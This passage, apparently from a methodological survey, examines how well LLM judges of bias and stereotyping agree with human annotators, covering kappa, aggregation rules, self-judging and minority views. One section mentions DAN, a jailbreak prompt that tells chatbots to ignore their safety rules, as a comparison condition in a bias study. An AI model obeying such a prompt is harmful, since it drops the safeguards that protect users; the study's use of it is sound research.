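| Nawale and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Better of two answers; stereotype given to a group | 250 responses for each task | Human labels | – | Over 90% raw agreement |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Type of response; presence of a stereotype | – | Human labels | Somewhat above the judge's | κ 0.84 for type, 0.79 for stereotype |
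| Panda and colleagues | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek | Quality of an answer | 3 annotators, 1,200 responses | Mean score | α 0.82, κ 0.76 | ρ 0.78 to 0.86, weighted κ 0.80 to 0.87 |
| Staab and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Difference in treatment, from 1 to 5 | 47 crowd workers, 352 sets of answers | Individual and average scores | Mean standard deviation 0.8 | Gaps similar to those between people |

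### Narrow questions get higher agreement

People and LLM judges agree most on questions that have a fairly definite answer. In one INDIC-BIAS scenario, migrant workers from the North Eastern and Jharkhandi communities argue during an education programme. One group mocks the other's attachment to its villages, and the other group mocks the first for lacking common sense. The model has to write a report of the incident without being told which group is which. The judge only has to identify which insult the model attached to which community. This is mostly reading comprehension, which helps explain why people and the judge agreed more than 90% of the time.

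The other INDIC-BIAS task is more subjective. The judge compares two answers on relevance, helpfulness, depth and tone, then picks the better one overall. Nawale and colleagues report a single agreement rate for both tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the judge agreed with people less often on this one.

Kumar and colleagues had their judge first sort responses into five types: refusals, irrelevant answers, repetitions of the prompt, answers with a warning and plain answers. Its kappa with people was 0.84 on this easier task and 0.79 on the harder one of deciding whether a response contained a stereotype. The second figure is still high, but part of that task is quite mechanical. In one test, the judge only has to say which of two people the model put in the lower-status role. In another, it rates the framing, tone and argument of a whole essay on a four-point scale. I expect agreement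 is lower on the essays, and a combined figure would hide this.

Panda and colleagues found the highest agreement between people and judges, but both scored the answers for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity, not bias. Many of the faults were easy to check. One model invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions, and another recommended captions to someone with a visual impairment. Raters could spot the second mistake whatever their views on disability.

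Bias enters only when the two scores in a pair are compared. An answer counts as degraded if it scores at least 5% lower than the answer to the same question without the disability, so a drop from 8 to 7 is enough. The human check covered the scores themselves, and differences between scores are usually noisier. Suppose that a judge's scores correlate with people's at 0.84, and that scores for the two answers in a pair correlate at 0.6, whoever gives them. The correlation between the judge's differences and people's differences is then

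(0.84 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.6

The 0.6 for paired answers is invented, but any positive value below 0.84 lowers the result. A judge can therefore be good at telling strong answers from weak ones but much worse at detecting the small drops that the study counts as bias.

Panda and colleagues report p-values between 0.001 and 0.012 for their correlations, but correlations this strong across 1,200 responses would have p-values very close to zero. The reported values would fit roughly ten data points, so either they are wrong or the correlations compare averages over groups of responses. Averages tend to correlate more strongly than single scores because individual errors cancel out. The weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.87 don't have this problem, so they are safer to quote.

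### How much does rarity explain?

The two studies with the lowest kappas, by Hida and by Nikeghbal, both used samples in which most outputs were unbiased. Kumar and colleagues had a more even mix. When their models completed sentences, the judge found stereotypes in 36% of completions about race, 55% about caste and 69% about social class. Since kappa falls as one label becomes rare, part of the gap between the kappas of 0.79 and 0.31 comes from the mix of outputs rather than the quality of the judges.

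The rarity of biased texts would account for about 0.10 of the gap in kappa. A judge with a kappa of 0.79 on texts of which half are biased labels 89.5% of them correctly, if it makes errors equally often in both directions. With the same error rates, its kappa drops to about 0.69 when only 18% of the texts are biased. The remaining gap of about 0.38 presumably comes from harder questions, subtler texts and a weaker judge, since gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024.

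INDIC-BIAS reports only raw agreement, so its kappa has to be guessed. An agreement of 90% corresponds to a kappa of 0.80 if both labels are equally common, and 0.73 if one label makes up three quarters of the total. Kappa would be far lower if one label were very rare, but that is unlikely here because models often produced the expected stereotypes, some in over 70% of cases.

The figures from Hida and colleagues allow a closer look at what moderate agreement means in practice. Their raw agreement, kappa and AC1 all fit the following counts for the 125 replies:

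| | Replies |
|---|---|
| Judge and majority both say "biased" | 10 |
| Only one of them says "biased" | 26 |
| Neither says "biased" | 89 |

The published figures give only a range for how the 26 disagreements divide. The human majority must have called between 18 and 28 replies biased. The judge found 10 of these, or between 36% and 56%, which is a weaker result than its AC1 of 0.70 suggests.

Whether the judge's errors matter depends on how the labels are used. If the judge misses about as many biased replies as it wrongly flags, its estimate of the overall rate of bias will be close to the majority's. But Hida and colleagues also report that bias often disappears from a conversation and later comes back, and that finding depends on labeling individual replies correctly.

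One of their printed conversations, about the opinion that children are more trouble than they are worth, shows the difficulty. The human majority labelled the second, fourth and fifth replies biased, while the judge labelled only the fourth. The majority's labels therefore show bias returning after an unbiased reply, and the judge's do not. The fourth and fifth replies are very similar. Both list reasons for not having children, call the concerns valid, and then mention the rewards of parenthood. It is hard to see why the judge labelled only the fourth biased.

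### Authors, students and crowd workers

The three authors in Hida's study did not agree unusually well, even though they worked on the same project. Their kappa was only 0.35, well below the 0.54 and 0.55 for the graduate students who annotated in Nikeghbal's study. Rarity again explains some of this gap, but Hida's study still has no high agreement that authorship could explain.

The judge's agreement with the authors was close to their agreement with one another, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.35. This is a fair result, though slightly generous to the judge, since a majority label is usually easier to match than one person's. The judge may still match people poorly, because the authors' agreement with one another may itself be poor.

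In the second round of Hida's study, the authors also agreed more with one another after seeing the judge's reasons, with their kappa rising from 0.35 to 0.68. The procedure made some increase almost certain, because they reviewed only labels that differed from the judge's and could either keep them or switch to the judge's.

Annotators' training and supervision seem to affect their agreement with LLM judges more than whether they wrote the paper. Nikeghbal and colleagues held detailed training sessions and gave the students the same prompts as the judges. They also showed the students the biased opinion behind each output to reduce the influence of personal beliefs. In the AccessEval study, a senior adjudicator replaced the score whenever the three annotators' scores had a standard deviation above 2, as with scores of 8, 8 and 4. This removes the most disputed answers from the reference,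 so a judge has fewer hard cases on which to disagree.

These precautions are sensible for applying a written rule consistently but less helpful for learning whether people find an output unfair. Trained annotators and a judge given the same prompt may agree mainly because both follow it, in which case a defect in the prompt will affect both. Under Nikeghbal's main prompt, for example, generalizations about a group are not biased if they don't impose restrictions on it. Many people would disagree, but annotators who follow the instructions can't record that disagreement.

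Staab and colleagues came closest to asking ordinary people. They recruited 75 crowd workers and gave each 15 questions, plus one in which the two summaries to compare were identical. They removed 26 people who reported a difference between the identical summaries and two others who gave nearly the same score throughout. The remaining 47 people's scores still varied a good deal, with an average standard deviation of 0.8 on a five-point scale for items that several people had rated.

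### Why people's scores were more compressed

In Staab's study, people's scores rose with those of the judge, GPT-5-mini, but over a narrower range. People tended to score higher than the judge where it gave a low score, and slightly lower where it gave a high one. The most obvious explanation is that people see bias in less extreme terms than GPT-5-mini does, but there are at least two others.

People and the judge read different material. The judge read the full answers, three for each version of a question. These often ran to a page each, so another model, GPT-5.2, condensed them into about six short points per group for the crowd workers. Staab and colleagues accept that this may have reduced some differences.

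The loss is probably greater for some kinds of bias than for others. GPT-5.2 wrote the summaries under instructions to focus on facts and recommendations rather than superficial tone, though also to note clear differences of style. But tone was among the most common forms of bias the judge found in answers to men and women. A summary can easily show that a male founder was told to ask for 40% of the company and a female founder for 33%, as in one pair of answers from Grok 4, but it is much less likely to show that one of them got a warmer or more condescending reply. The human check is therefore weakest for a kind of bias that the benchmark often reports.

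The other explanation is statistical. Staab and colleagues grouped items by the judge's score and averaged the people's scores within each group. Suppose the judge and the people have identical standards but both make random errors. The items that the judge scored 4 will include some that deserved a 3 and got a 4 by mistake. People won't repeat those mistakes, so their average for the group will be below 4. The reverse happens at the bottom of the scale. To distinguish this from a real difference in standards, one could group the items by people's scores and average the judge's. If the judge's scores now look compressed, random error is at least part of the cause.

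Staab and colleagues also compared the score gaps between two people with those between a person and the judge. The two distributions looked similar, so they conclude that the judge behaves like an average human rater. On its own, this test is quite easy to pass. When raters vary as much as these did, a judge that always answered 3 would never be far from anyone, and might even look closer to people than they are to each other. The rising trend in people's scores is better evidence, because a judge that always gave the same answer could not produce it.

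### Judges that disagree with each other

Nikeghbal and colleagues ran three judges on the same outputs. The Bias Judge used Llama 3.3 70B with a prompt that defined direct and implicit bias. The NLI Judge, named after natural language inference, classified whether the output enforced, agreed with, was neutral toward or contradicted the biased opinion. The third judge was Granite Guardian, an IBM model trained to detect risky content.

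| Judges compared | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias Judge and NLI Judge | 79% | 0.53 |
| Granite and Bias Judge | 67% | 0.16 |
| Granite and NLI Judge | 70% | 0.13 |

Granite and the Bias Judge agreed 67% of the time, only somewhat more than the 61% or so that their label frequencies alone would produce. Granite's average kappa with the four students was just 0.10. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that Granite did poorly because it was trained on shorter texts. Many of the outputs were long, and some stated a stereotype before rejecting it, or rejected one before stating it.

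Two of the students used the Bias Judge's prompt (kappa 0.54) and two used the NLI Judge's (kappa 0.55). The paper's table labels these figures as agreement among annotators. But in the text, the same two numbers accompany a statement that the students agreed more with each other and with the judge whose prompt they shared, so the figures may include the judge as a third rater. Either way, the paper's remark that its automated judges aligned strongly with people can't apply to Granite.

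The choice of judge changed the results for particular models. The rates below, for five of the eleven models, count a case as biased if either of two versions of the false conversation led to a biased answer.

| Model tested | Bias Judge | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 43% |
| Command R 35B | 83% | 46% |
| Phi-4 14B | 51% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 28% |

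Both judges put the same three models at the top, so even a poor judge seems able to detect very large differences. Of the other two, Phi-4 looks worse than Mistral according to the Bias Judge but much better according to Granite. Someone choosing between Phi-4 and Mistral would need to know which judge to trust, and Granite's kappa of 0.10 with people is a good reason not to trust Granite.

LLM judges can also agree closely with each other. Staab and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rescore all the answers to questions about sex, and its scores differed little from GPT-5-mini's. This agreement makes it less likely that their results depend on the quirks of one model, but it is weaker evidence that the scores match people's, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

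### Judges that mark their own answers

Another problem is that some judges were also among the models tested. Hida and colleagues avoided this by excluding gpt-4o-mini from the models they evaluated, but Llama 3.3 70B judged its own answers in both the Nikeghbal and Nawale studies. There is no obvious sign that it favored its own answers. It gave itself the highest bias rate of any model in the first study and was among the models with the strongest stereotyping in the second.

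Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training hides bias on obvious tests but leaves it in place on subtle ones. Their clearest example of a difference between tests is GPT-5.4-mini. When choosing between two groups in a decision, it picked the stereotypical option 100% of the time when it answered. When it completed sentences, the figure was 57%, compared with an average of about 82% for all seven models.

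The two figures were scored differently: a text-matching program scored the decisions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored its own sentences. If it scored them too leniently, that accounts for some of the 43-point gap. The overall kappa of 0.79 can't rule this out, because a judge could score six models' answers accurately and the seventh's leniently without lowering overall agreement much. A separate kappa for GPT-5.4-mini's own answers would be more informative.

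Staab and colleagues face a milder version of the problem, since GPT-5-mini judged answers from GPT-5, which had some of the lowest bias scores. They note that GPT-5-mini scored answers slightly lower than Claude did, and so did not overstate bias. But the concern with a related judge is that it will understate bias. The relevant test is whether GPT-5-mini's scores fell further below Claude's for GPT-5's answers than for other models' answers.

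### Political slant

None of these human checks is good evidence about political slant. Kumar and colleagues come closest, because one of their nine categories covers parties, ideologies and public figures. Models gave stereotypical answers about 84% of the time in this category, more often than in any other. The LLM judge is unlikely to have caused this result, because the rate was about 99% on a fill-in-the-blank test scored by text matching and about 96% on sentence completion, which the judge scored.

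However, these tests measure whether a model links a party or ideology with the trait that people expect. An answer can make that link without favouring either side, or favour one side without using a stereotype. The paper's main text also doesn't break down the kappa of 0.79 for stereotypes by category, so the judge could have done better or worse on politics than on caste or gender.

OpenAI's political evaluation, described earlier, needs its own check against human judgments for the same reason, and agreement could differ across its five axes. The choice of people also matters more here than in most tests of stereotyping, because a panel drawn mainly from one party could agree closely with a grader and still leave the other party unconvinced. The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall would be a better starting point, since it recorded how both Democrats and Republicans saw the same models'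 answers.

### Offensive language mistaken for bias

Agreement on a random sample can also hide a failure on one kind of text. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared their false conversations with DAN ("Do Anything Now"), an older prompt that tells a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Chatbots that follow it often become crude. The Bias Judge labeled 65% of the answers from Google's Gemma 2 27B as biased when DAN was used, compared with 27% for the false conversations.

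In DAN answers on which the judges disagreed, the researchers found that the Bias Judge and Granite had flagged offensive or inappropriate language that was not necessarily directed at the group in question. For example, a chatbot might swear at the user while refusing to endorse a claim about immigrants. The NLI Judge often labelled such answers unbiased because it assessed whether they supported the claim and gave less weight to the wording.

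When the NLI Judge and the Bias Judge disagreed about a DAN answer, the majority of the four students sided with the NLI Judge 83% of the time. Both judges could only answer yes or no, so the Bias Judge matched the majority in at most 17% of these cases. Yet the two judges agreed on 79% of outputs overall, and a researcher could not tell from that figure that one of them was unreliable on crude text. Relying on the Bias Judge would have made Gemma 2 look far more biased under DAN than it was. A researcher who expects swearing, slang or other unusual language in the outputs would need to include enough of it in the human check and report agreement on it separately.

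## How the choice between individual and aggregated labels changes the result

The studies of biased outputs compared their judges with majority labels, mean scores or individual labels. Switching between these references can raise or lower a judge's agreement, even if neither the judge nor any person changes an answer.

### Six ways to combine the same ratings

An aggregation rule turns several individual labels into one reference label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes this as a kind of election in which the annotators vote and the labels are the candidates. Different aggregation rules can produce different reference labels from the same individual labels, just as different voting rules can elect different winners from the same ballots.

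Suppose five annotators, A to E, rate three chatbot replies from 1 (not biased) to 5 (extremely biased), and a score of 3 or more counts as a vote for "biased".

| | A | B | C | D | E | Votes for "biased" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 of 5 | 3.2 |
| Reply 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 2.2 |
| Reply 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 of 5 | 1.6 |

Unlike a majority vote, a mean reflects how strongly the annotators felt, so two scores of 5 outweigh three scores of 2 on reply 1. A cautious developer might call a reply biased if any annotator does. In expert adjudication, a specialist decides the disputed replies. Here the specialist agrees with the majority on replies 1 and 2 but recognizes a coded insult in reply 3 that only E had noticed. A project can also give more weight to annotators it considers reliable, and in this example D's vote counts three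 times. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each label instead of selecting a single one.

| Rule | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not biased | Biased | Not biased |
| Mean of 3 or more | Biased | Not biased | Not biased |
| Biased if anyone says so | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Expert adjudication | Not biased | Biased | Biased |
| D's vote counts triple | Biased | Biased | Not biased |
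| Soft label (share saying "biased") | 40% | 60% | 20% |

Each rule gives a different set of verdicts on the three replies. A judge that flags only reply 1 would agree with the mean on all three, the weighted vote on two, the majority vote on one and the expert on none.

The rule for combining labels also affects how common bias seems to be. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one as sexist or not. All three found sexism in 24% of the comments, a majority found it in 42%, and at least one person found it in 58%.

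Calling a text biased if any annotator says so protects small minorities, but it works badly with large panels. If each annotator mistakenly flags a harmless text 5% of the time, a panel of three will flag it 14% of the time and a panel of 100 will flag it 99% of the time. Oesterling and colleagues suggest a more robust version, which combines rules fitted to the overall majority with rules fitted to underrepresented groups. A text then counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. One careless annotator can't cause a text to be flagged, because each group's rules come from its own majority. They present this as a way to model annotators, not as a replacement for majority voting.

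Weighting annotators by reliability can work against minorities. Without an answer key, a project usually has to estimate reliability from how often a person agrees with the others, so someone with an unusual but sincere view loses influence just as a careless annotator does. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) similarly criticizes kappa and alpha, arguing that projects can reach high values only by removing annotators or labels that diverge. That claim is too strong, since clearer instructions can also raise agreement, but removal is easier.

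*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) contrasts majority voting, which gives every annotator equal weight, with tasks such as medical labelling or translation, where some people clearly know more than others. Each project has to decide how much more weight, if any, to give some annotators. This is hard for bias judgments, because the person who knows most about an insult may be its target rather than the company's policy expert.

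A majority label can fit some groups better than others even when every annotator's vote counts equally. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured annotators' agreement with the aggregated labels in a sentiment dataset. Average agreement was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant report that aggregating safety labels erases differences between people who belong to different combinations of groups, and that the labels still contradict one another afterwards.

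### Agreement with a majority is easier than agreement with a person

Researchers often find that an LLM judge agrees with the human majority more than people agree with each other, and conclude that the judge is as good as a person. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) is an example, though it studies historical revisionism rather than bias toward groups. Five people labelled 30 responses and agreed with one another at an AC1 of 0.560, while the LLM judges' majority vote agreed with the human majority vote at 0.724. The paper concludes that the judges are at least as consistent as human annotators.

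The two figures are not comparable, because voting removes some individual mistakes. Suppose every text has a true label, and three annotators and a judge each get it right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The majority is right if at least two of the three annotators are right:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The judge agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

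0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 0.74

The judge agrees with the majority label 74% of the time, while two people agree with each other 68% of the time, even though the judge is exactly as accurate as each person. If the two labels are equally common, kappa is 0.48 for the judge and 0.36 for the two people. Taking a majority on both sides, as in the study of revisionism, raises agreement further. Under the same assumptions, two separate panels of three would agree 81% of the time. LLM judges tend to share errors, so a vote among them probably raises agreement by less.

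A fairer test compares the judge and each person with the same reference. It must also leave each person's own vote out of the majority label they are compared with. In this example, an annotator who is one of the three voters matches the majority label 84% of the time, because their own vote helps decide it.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people and an LLM choose the more persuasive of two arguments. The LLM matched the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56% of the time. The study also removed one person at a time and compared both that person and the LLM with the remaining annotators. The LLM agreed with them at least as often as the removed person did in 84.1% of comparisons. Ties count in the LLM's favour, but this is still much better evidence than 72% against 56%, because the LLM and the person are compared with the same annotators. The average majority contained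 about 65% of the annotators, so a typical person presumably matched it about 65% of the time. The LLM's advantage would then be nearer 7 points than 16.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared LLMs' agreement with people on political texts to people's agreement with one another, instead of treating human labels as the truth. They found the two levels of agreement comparable for recent models.

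### Agreement with an average score

Aggregation can inflate a judge's apparent agreement with human raters much more when the reference is the mean of many scores. Suppose each rater's scores and the judge's scores are scaled to have a variance of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters, and r the correlation between the judge and any one rater.

The judge's covariance with each rater is r, so its covariance with their mean is also r. The variance of the mean comes from n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of ρ, divided by n²:

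variance of the mean = (n + n(n − 1)ρ) / n² = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the judge's standard deviation is 1. Therefore

correlation with the mean = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is √(3 / 1.4), or 1.46, for three raters and √(100 / 20.8), or 2.19, for 100. A judge that correlates with each person at 0.2, as people do with each other, will therefore correlate at 0.29 with the mean of three people and at 0.44 with the mean of 100. Adding raters beyond 100 makes little difference, since the multiplier can never exceed 1/√ρ, which is 2.24 here.

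In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots the same requests under different Chilean names and looked for differences in the advice. Two LLM judges rated each reply from 1 to 5 for technicality and helpfulness. To check the judges, five people rated 198 replies, with three ratings for each reply. Both judges correlated more strongly with the mean human score than people did with each other. Abeliuk and colleagues say this is likely because averaging smooths out individual noise.

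The formula gives a rough idea of how much averaging explains. Dividing each judge's correlation by the multiplier for three raters estimates its correlation with one person.

| | Two people | Judge and mean of three | Judge and one person (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicality | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Averaging accounts for between half and two thirds of the gap. The judges still seem to predict one person's score better than another person does. Part of this remaining advantage may come from selection, because Abeliuk and colleagues reported the judge that correlated best with people for each quality. Each pair of people had only about 60 replies in common, so the human correlations are imprecise. As in the AccessEval study, the scores measure the quality of a reply, so bias would appear only as a difference between scores.

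### When the minority means it

Both calculations fit cases where people differ because they make mistakes. They can mislead badly where people differ by conviction.

Suppose 70% of people consider a certain kind of joke harmless, 30% consider it biased, and everyone always answers accordingly. A judge that calls every such joke harmless will match every majority label from a large panel but contradict the minority every time. This judge is only as reliable as any person in the majority. However, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time, so comparing 100% with 58% makes the judge look far more reliable than a person.

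Adding annotators makes this harder to notice. The majority of a random panel of three will say "harmless" with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The minority view therefore still determines about one reference label in five. With 100 annotators it almost never does, and the labels look perfectly consistent.

For scores, the formula still gives the right number, but researchers may misinterpret it. Suppose a judge gives the same scores as 70 of 100 raters, and the other 30 give exactly the reverse. The judge's average correlation with a rater is 0.4, and the average correlation between raters is about 0.15. The formula then gives a correlation of 1 with the mean score. Someone who took the disagreement for noise would conclude that the judge had perfectly captured what the raters had in common, although 30 of them would consider it wrong about every text.

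Vote counts alone cannot show whether annotators hold different views or some of them made mistakes. A split of about 70 to 30 can reflect a real difference of opinion, but it can also occur when each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies disagreement over whether posts are hateful or merely offensive, with three annotators per post, and acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean one annotator misread the post.

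Bazaid and Zubiaga had annotators label 96 comments again, and the new labels differed from the annotators' own earlier ones 6.6% of the time on average. Pairs of different annotators disagreed on about 23% of comments. The difference of about 16 points, roughly 70% of the disagreement between annotators, comes from steady differences between people. Some annotators may have remembered their first answers, which would make this share too high. Inattention is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since every annotator labelled at least 95% of the clear test comments correctly.

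These steady differences between annotators affected how well an LLM appeared to do. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, agreed with two of the Moroccan annotators on 83% to 85% of comments but with the third on only 73%. The third labeled 35% of comments sexist, while the other two labeled 53% to 54% sexist. Whenever those two agreed, their label became the majority label. GPT-5.6 Terra's best score against majority labels was on the Moroccan comments, but that score does not show its lower agreement with the third annotator.

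### GPT-4 and the average DICES rating

*Annotation alignment*, an early study that measured both people and LLMs against the same average, used the DICES-350 conversations. Movva, Koh and Pierson asked five leading LLMs of 2024 how safe each chatbot reply was and compared their ratings with those of 112 people. The ratings again covered overall safety, of which unfair bias was only one part.

GPT-4's yes-or-no ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average human rating. The median annotator's ratings correlated at 0.51, and GPT-4's correlation was higher than that of about 81% of annotators. The comparison slightly favours the annotators because their own ratings are part of the average.

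When Movva and colleagues split the annotators at random into two halves, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.95, which implies a correlation of about 0.25 between two individuals. From that value alone, the formula predicts that one annotator will correlate with the full average at 0.51 and the mean of three annotators at 0.72, allowing for the fact that the full average includes their own ratings. The study reports the same two correlations.

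GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 with the aggregated ratings corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 with one person's ratings. It therefore predicted a person's ratings slightly better than another person would, and by this measure it was about as informative as one and a half annotators. Comparing 0.59 directly with the correlation of 0.25 between individuals would make GPT-4 seem more than twice as good as a person.

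Movva and colleagues had too little data to tell whether GPT-4 matched some racial or gender groups better than others, but they examined its disagreements with the majority of annotators. The two halves of the annotator panel agreed so closely that random human error is a poor explanation for these disagreements. GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most annotators called unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a sensitive subject, such as a relationship. GPT-4 was stricter than the majority on stereotypes and hate. It called 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators called safe, and in 15 of these the chatbot had either made a biased statement that annotators didn't find harmful, such as a positive stereotype, or answered a hateful remark neutrally.

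GPT-4 matched the crowd majority on 302 of the 350 conversations, or 86%. Wang and colleagues found that the company's experts disagreed with the majority on 119 of them. The two studies used slightly different pools of annotators, but if the majorities were the same, GPT-4 matched the experts on between 52% and 80% of conversations. Its ratings therefore agree quite well with the crowd majority but perhaps poorly with the experts.

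### Effects on the ranking of systems

Developers often care more about which of several systems is best than about any one score. EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, tested whether the ranking of systems depends on the kind of label. Six crowd workers of varied age and sex labelled each tweet, answering "yes" if it was sexist or if it described or criticized sexism, so a "yes" does not always mean that the tweet was unfair to women (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of EXIST 2023*).

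The organizers scored systems in three ways. The first compared yes-or-no answers with majority labels and dropped the most contested tweets, those on which the annotators split three to three. These made up 269 of the 2,076 test tweets, or 13%. The second compared the same yes-or-no answers with the share of annotators who chose each label. The third compared those shares with the probabilities that systems assigned to each label. The table shows the ranks of some submitted entries.

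| Entry | Yes/no answers, majority labels | Yes/no answers, vote shares | Probabilities, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario_3 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Mario_1 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| roh-neil_1 | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| CIC-SDS.KN_2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| SINAI_3 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| CLassifiers_3 | 18 | 19 | 2 |

The Mario entries, the best under majority labels, stayed on top when their yes-or-no answers were compared with the vote shares. They fell only when the organizers scored their probabilities. The ranking therefore depended mostly on whether the systems had to produce yes-or-no answers or probabilities, and little on whether the reference kept the disagreement. A system that is good at picking the likelier label can still be bad at estimating how many people would choose it.

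The ranks also exaggerate the change, because the scores were close. On a scale where a perfect system scores 1, the best probabilities scored 0.642 and those of Mario_1, in 14th place, scored 0.604. Using vote shares as the reference had a clearer effect on the scores, since a system that always reproduced the majority label would score only 0.69.

Two judges can also have similar scores but make opposite errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared GPT-5.6 Terra with AraBERT, a smaller Arabic model that they trained on their annotators' labels. Against the majority labels, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and AraBERT 0.77 on macro-F1, which balances performance on sexist and non-sexist comments. GPT-5.6 Terra was most often wrong on comments that one annotator in three had called sexist, and labelled 51% to 59% of them sexist. AraBERT tended to err by missing comments that two in three had called sexist.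 If a comment counted as sexist whenever any annotator said so, many of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors would become correct answers, but AraBERT's misses would still be errors.

When GPT-5.6 Terra was asked how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist, its answers were closer to the actual vote shares than its yes-or-no answers were, and they matched the majority slightly better. The same question made most of the smaller Arabic-language LLMs worse at predicting the majority.

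In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) asked whether an LLM that labels individual posts badly could still rank classifiers correctly. Three small LLMs labelled posts from three collections as hate speech or not. The researchers then ranked the same classifiers twice, once against LLM labels and once against human majority labels, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ.

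| LLM | DETESTS (Spanish) | HateXplain (English) | Measuring Hate Speech (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | κ 0.31, τ 0.95 | κ 0.34, τ 0.96 | κ 0.30, τ 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | κ 0.05, τ 0.93 | κ 0.03, τ 0.85 | κ 0.02, τ 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | κ 0.04, τ 0.89 | κ 0.01, τ 0.42 | κ −0.02, τ −0.75 |

Here κ measures the LLM's agreement with the human majority. Llama 3.1 barely agreed with people but ranked the classifiers mostly in the right order. The DeepSeek model nearly reversed the order on one collection.

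The high correlations are less impressive than they look because the classifiers were artificial. Piot and colleagues made each one by taking the human majority labels and flipping a certain percentage at random. Suppose an LLM matches the majority on a share a of posts, and a classifier has a share p of its labels flipped. The two agree on a share

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − p(2a − 1)

of the posts. If a is above 0.5, agreement falls steadily as p rises, so even an LLM that is right 60% of the time will rank the classifiers correctly given enough posts. If a is below 0.5, the order reverses. The study ranked classifiers by F1, a score that balances missed hate against false alarms and requires somewhat better labels when hate is rare, but the logic is similar.

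Real classifiers have systematic faults. One might miss subtle hostility and another might flag every swear word, and labels from an LLM that shares one of these faults will favour the classifier that has it. The experiment leaves this possibility out. Some of the agreement figures also need checking. The study reports that on HateXplain Llama 3.1 missed 2,794 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 691. If those counts cover the whole collection, its kappa should be about 0.53, not the reported 0.03. Even so, the LLMs' labels were much less useful for absolute scores. The classifiers' F1 scores were about 0.35 lower with Llama 3.1's labels than with human labels.

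The choice of human label can also change which judge looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested eight LLMs on 11 rating tasks. Raters usually have to choose one answer, even if they find two reasonable. The study compared these single answers with "response sets", which contain every answer a rater considers reasonable. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second worst when raters had to choose one answer. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

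A soft label also depends on how undecided raters choose. Suppose 30% of raters consider a comment toxic, 40% consider it harmless, and 30% find both answers reasonable. If the undecided raters split evenly, 45% of all raters will answer "toxic" and the majority label will be "harmless". If the undecided raters all choose "toxic" out of caution, the share will rise to 60% and the majority label will be "toxic", although nobody's opinion has changed. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal which answers raters find reasonable unless the task tells raters how to handle such cases, for example by offering "maybe" whenever both answers seem reasonable. Whoever uses the judge can then decide whether "maybe" should count as toxic.

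## Whether LLM judges and people diverge on contested outputs

If two of three annotators call a reply biased, a judge that answers "not biased" counts as wrong, even though it agrees with the third annotator. The judge or the two annotators may have misread the reply, or the reply and the instructions may allow either answer. A single disagreement doesn't show which of these happened, but a pattern across many might. If judges mostly go wrong on replies that also divide people, the replies or the instructions are probably a large part of the problem, while errors on replies that people agree about suggest a problem with the judge.

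### Fourteen tasks in political text

Nakamura and colleagues looked for this pattern in political science. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, with 100 randomly chosen texts per question. One question was whether a campaign message attacked the opponent, and another was whether a speech at the United Nations presented climate change as a security threat. These are ordinary text-coding questions, and none concerns whether a text is unfair to a social group, so the findings apply to bias judgments only by analogy.

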